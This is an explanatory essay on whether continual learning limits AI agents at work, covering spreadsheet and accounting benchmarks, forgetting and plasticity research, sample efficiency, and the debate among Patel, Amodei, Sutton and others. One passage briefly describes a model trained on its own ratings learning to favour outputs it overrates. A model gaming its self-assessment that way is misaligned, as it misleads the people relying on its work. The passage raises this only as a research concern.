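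These figures give a rough idea of how much fixing construction errors would help. The most accurate agent answered every question correctly on 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or harder. If 13% of its failures came from construction errors, eliminating those errors would raise its accuracy by only about five percentage points. This estimate doesn't count spreadsheets that give the right answers but break when someone changes the dates, which is still a common problem.

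Agents also have trouble reading workbooks that other people built. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) asked 70 workplace questions about complete files and required only a written answer. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts. One model left out three leases that qualified only through a clause listed on another sheet, where a filter hid one of the leases.

Accounting work combines several of these difficulties. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) tested models on closing a company's books at the end of the month. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. But no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts, and most of the failures examined were reasoning errors. Software designed for accounting agents raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average.

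### Whether office work has changed

Even a flawed spreadsheet model from an AI agent could save a lot of time. In one task in *FrontierFinance* (2026), about Cisco's purchase of the software company Splunk, a human expert took 20 hours to build the model and two AI agents took about 40 minutes each. Experts scored the human's model at 77.5% and the agents' models at 69.9% and 72.9%. An agent would save time here if someone could check and repair its model in less than about 19 hours. That seems likely if the faults are easy to find, but formulas that update correctly can spread the error from one misread instruction to thousands of cells.

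Anthropic's *How Shortcut uses Opus 4.6 to tackle complex spreadsheet work for enterprises* reports that the spreadsheet agent Shortcut has more than 100,000 users and supports over 1,000 companies. This is marketing from the company that supplies the underlying model, and it doesn't report how much work users save once the time spent checking results is counted. There is still no independent evidence that better formulas have changed how much finance teams produce or how many people they need.

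## What continual learning is

Continual learning usually means that an AI system improves through use and keeps the improvement. Suppose a finance team tells its agent in January to report revenue after refunds. A human analyst would need to be told only once. The agent may have practised on thousands of workbooks before its release, but none came from this firm, so it will get February's report right only if something from the January session carries over. People who call continual learning AI's missing ability don't all define it the same way, and some of their definitions make the claim much easier to defend than others.

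### Rival definitions

The broadest definition appears in the LessWrong essay *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, which calls an agent a continual learner if it "undergoes persistent updates during deployment". The updates can change its weights, context window, stored memories, tools or scaffold, which is the software that controls when the model runs and what input it gets. How well an agent learns is a matter of degree. An effective continual learner updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and skills efficiently, and keeps the abilities it already had.

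*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test for agents, expresses a similar idea as a formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here, θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the agent keeps outside them, such as notes and saved procedures, and e is the experience available at step n. The update rule U turns the old θ and s into new ones. An agent with fixed weights can still learn by changing s.

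A narrower definition counts only changes to θ. Patel uses it in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, and it was the usual meaning in neural network research before language models could use notes.

The most demanding definition covers the whole human capacity to grow into a job. Infinite Faculty describes continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, as people do. This could be hard to achieve. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) describe an ideal agent with a single uninterrupted life, in which nobody undoes its mistakes or tells it when one task ends and another begins. They list ten properties they want it to have, including the ability to learn skills before those skills earn any reward. They know of no published test in which one agent showed all ten.

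*Continual Learning Exam* also divides continual learning into five tiers, according to how much of the process the agent manages for itself. For the finance agent, they might look like this:

1. Fixed rules determine what the agent saves and when it uses it. It adds every correction to a file and reads the file before each report.
2. The agent decides what to learn within one kind of work, and checks and revises it. It works out that one of the corrections applied only to last year's audit.
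3. It adapts to unfamiliar kinds of work without people designing a new procedure for each. It takes over payroll and keeps whatever still applies.
4. It designs its own research into a problem that someone gives it, such as why customers pay late.
5. It also chooses which problems to research.

Products such as OpenAI's Codex have the rule-based memory of tier 1 and some early signs of tier 2. The tiers rank agents by independence, not by how much they learn or how reliably they remember. Many good employees never do anything like what tiers 4 and 5 describe.

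The definition of continual learning affects whether it is the bottleneck. If the term covers everything people do to become good at a job, then an AI that can't get better at a job lacks continual learning by definition, and the term doesn't explain why the AI fails to improve. If it covers only changes to the weights, then the claim that continual learning is the bottleneck could be false, because an agent with fixed weights and good notes might still do the job.

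### Four hard cases

| | Any lasting update | Weights only | Growing into a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that keeps notes | Yes | No | If the notes improve its work |
| A model retrained monthly on its users' sessions | Yes | Yes | Only from one release to the next |
| A model with a year-long context window | Yes, until the session ends | No | For up to a year |
| A person whose skills fade | Yes | Yes, if connections in the brain count as weights | Yes |

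A useful definition of continual learning has to require better work as well as a lasting change. An agent that writes "report revenue after refunds" in a file has changed in a lasting way, but its work improves only if it finds and follows that note when it needs it. If it collects 500 notes and never finds the right one, it has a memory but hasn't learned much.

Monthly retraining is harder to classify. Suppose that each month a developer collects its coding agent's successful sessions and trains the next release on them. Experience from real use has changed the weights, so even the weights-only definition seems to apply. But the short essay *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that this doesn't count, because it improves the model's general picture of how the world works but not its record of the current situation. March's release might be better than February's at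 using accounting software and still contain nothing about a deadline that the finance team moved on Tuesday. It seems fair to call this continual learning with a delay of up to a month. The delay hardly matters for a coding technique that thousands of users need, but it makes the learning useless for tracking the finance team's deadline. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* would also exclude a model that its developer retrained from scratch each time.

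With a year-long context window, the agent could follow January's instruction in December without any change to its weights. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* treats very long contexts as a weaker form of continual learning than weight changes that last indefinitely. For a nine-month project, the difference might not matter. But at the end of the year the agent would lose what it had learned, and a second copy that joined the team in June would have none of that knowledge unless someone gave it the first copy's history.

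A definition of continual learning that allowed no forgetting would exclude every human. A translator who spends ten years as a manager will get rusty in Spanish, but it would probably return with practice. The forgetting would be catastrophic if a one-week management course erased the translator's Spanish. *Continual Learning*, the web page of a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, calls for resistance to catastrophic forgetting but also for "gracefully forgetting" some information, because a system of fixed size has to use its capacity well.

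### How new training overwrites old abilities

Training a neural network on a new task can overwrite what it learned before, because the network uses the same weights for many tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* traces this discovery to 1989 research on training networks on one task after another.

A toy network with two weights, a and b, is enough to show how. On an old task, the network's answer is a + b, and the right answer is 2. Earlier training has set both weights to 1, so the network gets this task right. On a new task, its answer is a alone, and the right answer is 3. The training algorithm measures the error on the new task, (a − 3)², and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

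new weight = old weight − η × slope of the error for that weight

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. With η at 0.1 and a at 1, the slope is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4, so a rises to 1.4. After many more steps it gets close to 3. The weight b doesn't affect the new task, so its slope is zero and it stays at 1. The network now gets the new task right, but its answer to the old one has gone from 2 to 4.

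The network could have learned both tasks, since a = 3 and b = −1 would make both answers right. The algorithm missed that solution because the new examples didn't measure performance on the old task. If the developer had mixed in some old examples, a technique called replay, the error on those would have pushed b down as a went up.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a small language model with 2 million weights. They trained it to add numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort digits, and finally to add while keeping only the last three digits of the sum. Learning each new task destroyed its accuracy on the earlier ones. They then repeated the training using replay without stored examples. Before each new task, they saved a copy of the model and used it to generate examples of the tasks it had already learned. Training on these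 along with the new examples eliminated the forgetting.

Replay can't add capacity to a network. If the toy network also had to learn a third task, whose answer is b alone and should be 5, no values of a and b would work for all three tasks. Marek and colleagues estimate that modern language models can store about 2–4 bits per weight. They used replay while teaching Spanish to two models trained mostly on English. The model with plenty of spare capacity learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The other, which had 6 million weights and had already trained on about 17,000 tokens per weight, got worse at English whenever its Spanish improved.

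Researchers call the conflict between keeping old abilities and learning new ones the stability–plasticity dilemma. These experiments suggest that it is a real limit only when a model is nearly full or when its training does nothing to protect the old abilities. Small commercial models could be close to full, because developers sometimes train them on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight to make them good and cheap to run.

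Forgetting may also destroy less than it appears to. Infinite Faculty describes studies in which most of the damage was in a network's final layers, which turn its internal signals into answers. The earlier layers still carried information about the old tasks, so retraining the final layers could restore performance on those tasks fairly easily. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found a similar pattern in language models. The forgetting was concentrated in the numbers a model uses to score possible next words, specifically those for words that rarely appeared in the new text. A small change to the training algorithm removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of the eight set-ups, while the eighth was unstable. Repairing those numbers after training recovered less than 5%, so this damage seems much easier to prevent than to undo.

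### When a network stops learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Lecture slides from McGill University (2026) show this in a network that learned to recognise more and more kinds of image, from 5 to 100. Many of its units went dormant (active less than 1% of the time), and its internal signals became less varied. That left the network with less to build on for learning the next kind of image. Continually adding random variation kept more of the units active.

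Meinert and colleagues point out that an agent can appear stable because it has stopped learning. It can also avoid forgetting by keeping a separate model for every task, but then its storage grows without limit. They also describe the stability gap, a temporary problem in which a network's old skills get sharply worse while it learns something new, then recover. A test at the end of training would miss this, but an employer who needed those skills during the drop would notice.

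### Why one employee's experience is so little data

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves from each example or attempt. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, which adds up to around 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 100,000 to a million times as much.

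At 2,000 words an hour, an employee takes in about 4 million words in a 2,000-hour working year. Meta's Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 4 million times as many. Most of the words the employee takes in would teach little about the job, and an important lesson might come up only once. A person can learn from one customer complaint, but a weight update based on one complaint has to be small, because a large update risks damaging the model's other abilities, as happened in the toy network when the weight *a* changed too much.

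Small updates to a model can add up if many users teach it the same thing. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model that learns which of its suggested edits programmers accept. According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, that model gets more than 400 million requests a day, all with that one objective. A single finance team can't supply nearly as much data about its own reporting habits.

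Feedback on the results of work is even scarcer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers a task on which an agent generates more than a million tokens and then learns only whether it passed or failed. That is at most one bit of information for the whole attempt. An employee would usually also hear what the client disliked.

People disagree about whether the gap shows that AI's learning algorithms are poor. The LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most such comparisons are unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects and people move. The essay cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game. When players couldn't use what they already knew about things like ladders and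 keys, they took over 20 minutes to finish, compared with under two in the original game.

In the comments, the researcher Steven Byrnes replied that giving AI the same preparation wouldn't close the gap. He said no existing program could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay makes a point more relevant to jobs. A trained model already has a vast general education, yet it still needs far more practice than an educated person to learn something like a new programming language. A lack of prior knowledge can't explain that difference, unless the model has the wrong kind of knowledge.

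Larger models learn more from the same data, but size alone probably can't make up the difference. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, give the standard formula for a model's prediction error:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers estimate the constants from experiments. An infinitely large model would eliminate the middle term, but only more data can shrink the last one. If the developer had split its computing budget optimally between size and data, making the model infinitely large would reduce the data needed for the same error by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the exponents Huang and colleagues report, 0.46 and 0.51, that is about 4. Dwarkesh Podcast gives a figure of about 10. Both are far below 100,000, though nobody knows whether the formula holds for models much larger than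 those in the experiments.

### What a model stores for each token

Models need far fewer examples to learn something in context than in training, and a few can be enough. Patel illustrates the difference by comparing how much Llama 3 70B stores per token in each case. For every token in the context window, the model saves a set of numbers that it uses to generate later tokens. It keeps these in the KV cache, which grows by about 320 KB per token. In training, the model stores what it learns only in its weights, which all 15 trillion tokens share.

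In context: 320 × 1,024 bytes × 8 = 2,621,440 bits per token

In training: 70 billion weights × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

Ratio: 2,621,440 ÷ 0.075 ≈ 35 million

A very long memory of this kind is expensive because it needs so much storage. If each word were one token, the employee's 4 million words would take up about 1.3 terabytes, more than nine times as much as the model's weights.

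The ratio doesn't show that a model learns 35 million times more from a token in context than from one in training. The cache is large, but the model calculates it from the text and the weights, so it adds no information to them. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any one. Counting 17 bits per token instead of 2.6 million reduces the ratio to about 230. The weights also hold less than the 16 bits each that the calculation assumes. If they can store only 2–4 bits each, the ratio rises to between about 900 and 1,800.

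The figure for training also depends on how much text the developer used. With half as much, the same model would have 0.15 bits of storage per token and the ratio would halve, even though the learning algorithm would be no better. A low figure also isn't necessarily bad, because training text repeats many facts, such as Einstein's birthday, and a model needs to store each one only once. Patel also thinks this kind of compression helps people generalise. So the comparison shows a large difference in how models use memory, but not whether a better algorithm could move one employee's experience into the weights.

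### Is the world too big to learn in advance?

In *Richard Sutton*, Patel interviewed Sutton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that people become useful at work by learning about their own small part of the world, including the people they work with and what those people like, and that the world is too large for anyone to have taught them all of this beforehand. He said that in a system that learns continually, such knowledge "just goes into the weights", and he rejected the idea that it belongs in a context window.

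This argument rests on what Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, call the big world hypothesis. In Javed's version, which Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) summarises, the world is so much larger than the agent that even unlimited data wouldn't let the agent represent the best action in every situation. It has to rely on approximations and keep revising them. Building a larger agent might not help. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) points out that any agent is part of its world, so the world must always have more capacity than the agent.

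*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, which holds that larger models trained on more tasks converge on the same representation of reality. If that is right, a model with enough varied training might cope with the real world without further learning. But even a perfect general understanding of accounting wouldn't include one team's decision about refunds. Sutton's argument is strongest for local facts like this, which don't exist when the developer trains the model. These facts are small enough that an agent could write many of them down. The argument therefore shows that an agent must learn on the job, but not that it must change its weights to do so.

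Sutton goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, saying, "All learning is continual." Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from the continual backpropagation algorithm. The McGill slides show that the algorithm preserves plasticity, but loss of plasticity is a different problem from forgetting, so the slides don't support his claim.

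Andrew Lampinen, who writes Infinite Faculty, thinks forgetting and loss of plasticity turned out to be the wrong problems to focus on. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) confirms that the field traditionally treated continual learning as a matter of preventing forgetting. Researchers usually studied it in small networks trained on many tasks. Large language models are trained in several stages on very different material, and Lampinen argues that this wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in earlier ones.

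Huang and colleagues, who include Lampinen, tested one reason why size helps. They withheld a rare task from a network for up to 1,280 training steps at a time before briefly showing it again. Small networks learned a little of the task each time and forgot it when training on common tasks resumed, while larger ones kept most of what they had learned and built on it. The larger networks had enough capacity to learn the common tasks thoroughly, so those tasks produced little error and only weak updates, which changed the rare task's weights very little. Language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights showed the same pattern. This supports Lampinen's view, although the experiments by Marek and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on spare capacity, which a model can use up.

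Lampinen thinks the harder problem is positive transfer, in which learning one thing makes it easier to learn the next. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up a new one faster, and learning it may improve their understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks but still can't learn an entirely new field as efficiently or reliably as that much training would suggest.

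Sutton agrees that transfer is important, and told Patel that forgetting is a case of bad generalisation, because training on one thing has the wrong effect on everything else. Sutton and Lampinen differ on the remedy. Sutton thinks nothing in gradient descent, the step-by-step weight adjustment that trains today's models, makes a network generalise well, and expects systems that learn from experience to replace language models. Lampinen thinks it may be enough for a language model to write notes, look them up when needed, and later train on what they contain. If it isn't, Lampinen suspects the problem is the sharp boundary between what a model learns in context and what it learns in its weights, since human memory has no such boundary.

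## The case that continual learning is the limit, and the replies

Sutton and Lampinen disagree about how machines should learn. Patel's claim is about work: without continual learning, AI models can do many of the tasks in a job but can't hold the job itself. Patel made the argument in June 2025 in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), and developed it that December in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). It has three premises and a conclusion:

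1. Employees are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. A job consists of many small skills that are specific to one workplace, so nobody can train a model in all of them beforehand.
3. Models can't pick up these skills from feedback, as employees do.
4. Models will therefore do many of the tasks in a job without being able to hold the job.

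The conclusion needs all three premises. It wouldn't follow if a model already had every skill or could quickly learn the ones it lacked.

### A hundred hours with transcripts

Patel spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast, meant to make automatic transcripts readable, find clips to post online and help write essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, so they should suit a language model, but Patel rated the results 5 out of 10. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), he rated a model's choice of clips about 7 out of 10. He still paid people to do such work because he could not coach a model to get better at it.

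The essay writing came closest to a controlled test. The model's suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, so Patel rewrote a paragraph and showed it to the model. Its suggestions for the next paragraph were good. Because the model and the essay were the same as before, the improvement suggests that a lack of learning had been holding the work back. But the improvement came from in-context learning, and Patel lost it when the session ended. He could have saved the rewritten paragraph and given it to the model at the start of the next session. If the suggestions had been good again, the model would have needed a convenient way to reload examples rather than a new kind of learning.

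The transcripts are weaker evidence. A score of 5 could mean that the model hadn't learned Patel's preferences or that it was a mediocre editor. A new employee wouldn't know those preferences on the first day either. A fair test would compare a person and a model on day one, then again after six months of the same corrections. Patel reports only that his human editors have become extremely good.

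Patel also asks the reader to imagine a saxophone class in which each student gets one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and has to play straight away. Nobody learns to play, however good the notes become. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), the students write the notes for one another, and Patel concludes that even an endless line of students would never produce one who played well on the first try.

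Playing the saxophone requires breath and finger control that nobody can fully put into words. Some office skills may be similar, such as sensing which moment in an interview will hold an audience. The analogy is less convincing when the missing knowledge is a fact or a rule. An experienced saxophonist who joins a new band can easily follow a written instruction to play the ballads slowly, as the leader prefers. A model trained on trillions of words is more like that saxophonist than like a beginner, at least when the job is writing.

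### Is learning what makes workers valuable?

In a comment on the June essay on Dwarkesh Podcast, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful but thought something else limited AI on most tasks. His example was programming, where AI agents did worse than people who had three hours for the task. Three hours is too short to learn much about a workplace, so a lack of on-the-job learning can't explain most of that gap. Greenblatt blamed the agents' general confusion and their weakness at working through a task in many steps. He accepted that learning might be the limit for Patel's podcast tasks.

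Progress in programming has since largely fit this objection. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code themselves. He also said that few users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, complained that it lacked a year's experience at their firm. Amodei was describing his own product, but agents had clearly improved a great deal at programming without continual learning.

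Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is a record of earlier work that a model can read. Amodei took this as support for his own view, since a model that can read in one session what a new engineer takes six months to learn doesn't need to learn on the job. The exchange narrows Patel's premise but doesn't refute it, because learning on the job matters most when a workplace keeps no such record, and Patel doubted that many other jobs keep one.

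Patel also questioned whether coding agents were as useful as people thought. He cited a study in which experienced developers working on code they already knew felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, and estimated that AI made the company's work 15–20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. The two figures come from different developers using different models, so both could be right.

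Amodei argued in July 2025 that AI could affect the whole economy even if nobody ever solved continual learning. On Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025), he imagined 10 million Nobel Prize winners who couldn't absorb anything new. He said they would have strange limitations but would still make many breakthroughs in biology. This is a good reply for research, because the whole world can use a discovery that one of them makes. It is less helpful for video editing, where knowing the host may matter more than how many editors there are or how brilliant they are.

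By February 2026, Amodei was saying that existing methods were enough to earn AI companies trillions of dollars. Patel doubted that AI would change the world very much without learning on the job. They may disagree less than it seems. Patel put total wages at more than $50 trillion a year. AI companies with annual revenue of $2 trillion would form one of the world's largest industries, but their revenue would equal only 4% of those wages. AI is often much cheaper than a person, so it might do far more than 4% of the work, but most people could still have jobs.

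Firms could also reorganise work around what models already do well, instead of looking for a model that fits an existing job. This is one reason to take seriously the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's view, quoted in Transformer, that models stuck near their current level could still have a "transformational impact". Patel's conclusion is about whether AI can hold jobs as they are now, and a firm might save a lot of money without using AI to fill any of those jobs.

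Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, partly supported Patel, telling him in November 2025 that the emphasis on continual learning was "important and correct". Sutskever pointed out that a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by learning. He imagined a superintelligent AI as a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who doesn't know much yet but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

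But Sutskever thinks the underlying problem is that models generalise worse than people do. People learn mathematics and programming well even though evolution can't have prepared them for either, which suggests to him that they have a better method of learning. If he is right, giving today's models a permanent memory would have limited benefit, because they would still learn too little from each experience. He was also describing the AI he would like to build, and didn't claim that continual learning most limited the output of existing models.

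Part of the disagreement is over what "intelligence" means. Patel contrasts learning with raw intelligence, but Greenblatt points out that people often count quick learning as part of intelligence. On that definition, a more intelligent model would also be a better learner, and it would be hard to separate progress in intelligence from progress in learning.

### Can developers train the skills in advance?

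Patel's example of a local skill comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides and deciding whether each dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. She expected AI to struggle with this, but the researcher replied that classifying images was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do it. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* accepts that they could, but argues that it wouldn't be worth the effort. Someone would have to build one training system for the way this laboratory prepares its slides and another for each small task after that, whereas a person can learn each task as it comes up.

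Whether training a model for a task is worthwhile depends on the cost and on how many workplaces share the task. Suppose it costs $20,000 to train a model to find macrophages, and the model saves a biologist, whose time is worth $60 an hour, two hours a week. The model saves $6,000 in a 50-week year, so it takes more than three years to pay for itself, and the laboratory might change how it stains its slides before then. If 100 laboratories prepared their slides the same way, the model would save them $600,000 a year and pay for itself in less than two weeks. It would pay for itself just as quickly in a single laboratory if an AI agent could do the training for $200.

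Patel also points out that AI laboratories pay other companies to build training environments for skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if models that could learn on the job were close, because people don't have to rehearse every program they might ever use. The spending has grown since then. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) puts the industry that produces this training material at $10 billion. Laboratories buy the environments by the thousand, and one might cover a task as narrow as using borrowed money to buy a company in another country.

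But this spending would make sense even if models could learn on the job, because teaching a model Excel once gives the skill to every copy, which is cheaper than having millions of copies learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. He also asks why laboratories that hope to automate their own research would teach models to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides, and one answer is that consultants are paying customers.

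Amodei gave Patel another reason for buying so many environments. He said Anthropic wants to give the model enough varied practice that it can handle tasks it hasn't seen, rather than cover every skill. He compared this with early language models. GPT-1 was trained mostly on fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. Later models, which used text from across the internet, could do tasks they weren't specifically trained for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices. If office work follows the same pattern, a model that has practised on thousands of companies' spreadsheets will quickly be able to interpret a new company's, but it will still lack information about that company's recent decisions.

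Developers can also specialise a model in stages by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a narrower set of examples. A legal AI company could do this for law, then for the law of one country, and then for one large firm. Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough even for Patel's podcast tasks. He suggested that an AI could run the whole process, but nobody had made it into an easy product. Patel had already objected that his editors never needed a specially built training environment for each part of their work. They noticed small things for themselves and thought hard about what the audience liked. That is an advantage for people, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning would fail.

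Frequent fine-tuning does cause problems. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) discussed them with Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten. According to 张's Chinese account of the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, O'Neill said a model begins to lose its general abilities after hundreds of small updates for one company. A model updated every working day would receive about 250 updates a year. Reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the weights only slightly, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Fine-tuning therefore seems better suited to a trade whose rules change slowly, such as property law, than to a job whose instructions change every day.

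Many copies of an AI could make up for slow learning by each one. In a comment on the December essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, imagined tens of thousands of AI agents collecting experience and organising their own training. If the agents needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, 10,000 of them working at once could learn it ten times as fast. Kokotajlo recognised that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. It wouldn't work for the job of Patel's editor either, because the copies would have only the Dwarkesh Podcast to learn from.

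### Can models learn from feedback?

Greenblatt also rejected Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is fundamentally different from how people learn at work. He said that people notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjust what they do. A developer could train a model the same way, using the user's comments and the model's own assessment of its work.

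Greenblatt thought models were worse at this because they learn less from each example and judge their own work less reliably, especially when training rewards them for judging it favourably. A model that trained on its own ratings of video clips might just learn to pick the kind of clip it overrates. Sutskever made a related point to Patel. Teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours, and they can tell from the start how well they are driving, so they don't need a teacher to score every turn.

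Even if the difference is only one of degree, it can be the binding constraint. If a model needs 1,000 corrections to learn what a person learns from one, the host will give up long before the model improves. But a gap like this can narrow gradually, making more jobs worth handing over as it does, so progress may not depend on a single breakthrough.

Nathan Lambert replied to Patel on Interconnects in 2025. He didn't expect models to learn the way people do, just as aircraft don't fly the way birds do. He argued that models lack the context of a job because nobody supplies it. He knew of no one who had collected all the relevant information about their work in a form that a model could easily read. All of his own writing for Interconnects came to an estimated 500,000 tokens, which would fit in the context windows of some existing models, but he had never tried giving it to one. He thought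 the problem lay in the software around the model, and that better systems for collecting and finding information would solve much of it.

Lambert's example shows how little anyone had tested Patel's premise. But a collection of finished articles omits most of what an editor learns, such as which drafts the writer rejected and why. Somebody has to record that, and they may not think to write down a preference until the model gets it wrong. Lambert himself agreed that models couldn't learn continually without better memory features.

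When Amodei and Patel discussed the video editor, Amodei said that a sufficiently capable AI could study earlier interviews, past edits and the audience's reactions online, and could ask Patel and the staff questions. He thought one of the main obstacles was computer use. Models' scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months, but the models still weren't reliable enough.

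Patel answered that a model can choose clips from a transcript without operating any software, and models still weren't good enough at it. This is a strong reply to the suggestion that computer use is the main obstacle, but it doesn't show that learning is the obstacle, because a model with poor judgment would also choose mediocre clips.

Amodei also expected a solution soon. In July 2025, he told Big Technology Podcast that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, but reinforcement learning had since largely overcome it. He said there was already some evidence that continual learning would also turn out to be easier than it looked. He didn't describe that evidence, and quick progress on reasoning is only weak evidence that continual learning will be solved quickly too. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was more doubtful. He told Transformer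 in early 2026 that an AI with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add what it learned without overwriting what it already knew, and nobody had demonstrated such a system.

### The forecasts

Patel and his critics put dates on their views, although they weren't all predicting the same thing.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
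|---|---|
| Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025 | Even odds that AI can do a small firm's taxes from start to finish by 2028 |
| Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025 | Even odds that AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, replying to that essay | Even odds of such learning by the end of 2028 |
| Lambert, Interconnects, 2025 | Better handling of context in 2026, and what feels like rapid adaptation in 2027 |
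| Patel, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* | A partial version in 2026, with human-level learning another 5 to 10 years away |
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted by Transformer | A satisfying solution in 2026 |
| Amodei, speaking to Patel, February 2026 | A good chance of a solution within one or two years |

The tax forecast is mainly about computer use. The AI would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices, fill in the form and submit it, all as well as a competent manager could in a week. Patel thought computer use in 2025 was about as advanced as language models had been at the time of GPT-2, which came four years before GPT-4. An AI could pass this test without remembering anything about the firm the following year, so success in 2028 wouldn't show that AI could learn continually.

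The 2032 forecast sets a much higher standard. After six months, an AI video editor would have to understand Patel's preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. Lambert's system might seem to adapt rapidly and still fall short of that. When Patel asked Amodei how soon AI would meet a similar standard, Amodei guessed one to three years, with roughly even odds.

Kokotajlo reached an earlier date mainly because he expected AI to speed up AI research. He argued that once models can do most of the programming, they will produce in months the ideas that would otherwise take years. In December 2025, Patel found this implausible. He doubted that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how such learning works, which people had been trying to do for most of a century. By November 2026, he had changed his mind about how soon AI would automate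 AI research, but later that month he still maintained that weak learning made models less productive.

Patel's other forecast can't be tested. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had told him that white-collar jobs would be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled, because it is so easy to collect data on the tasks. Patel replied that if progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Progress didn't stop, so if AI eventually replaces half of these jobs, nobody will know how many the models of June 2025 could have replaced after enough fine-tuning and reorganisation.

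### What Patel expected once models could learn

In June 2025, Patel expected continual learning to make models suddenly far more valuable. Copies of a model could work in every occupation and combine what they learned, which people can't do. The result might amount to a superintelligence even if nobody improved the underlying algorithms. Greenblatt thought this was reasonable but warned that it would take longer if efficient learning needed a lot of computing power. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that developers would soon use 10²⁷ to train a model. That is enough for about 3,300 lifetimes of learning, if a computer could learn as much from each operation as a brain does.

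By December, Patel expected the change to be gradual. The first version would work only partly, and competitors would soon replicate it. Each additional copy of the AI would also bring less benefit. The first 1,000 AI consultants might all learn a great deal from their work, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed.

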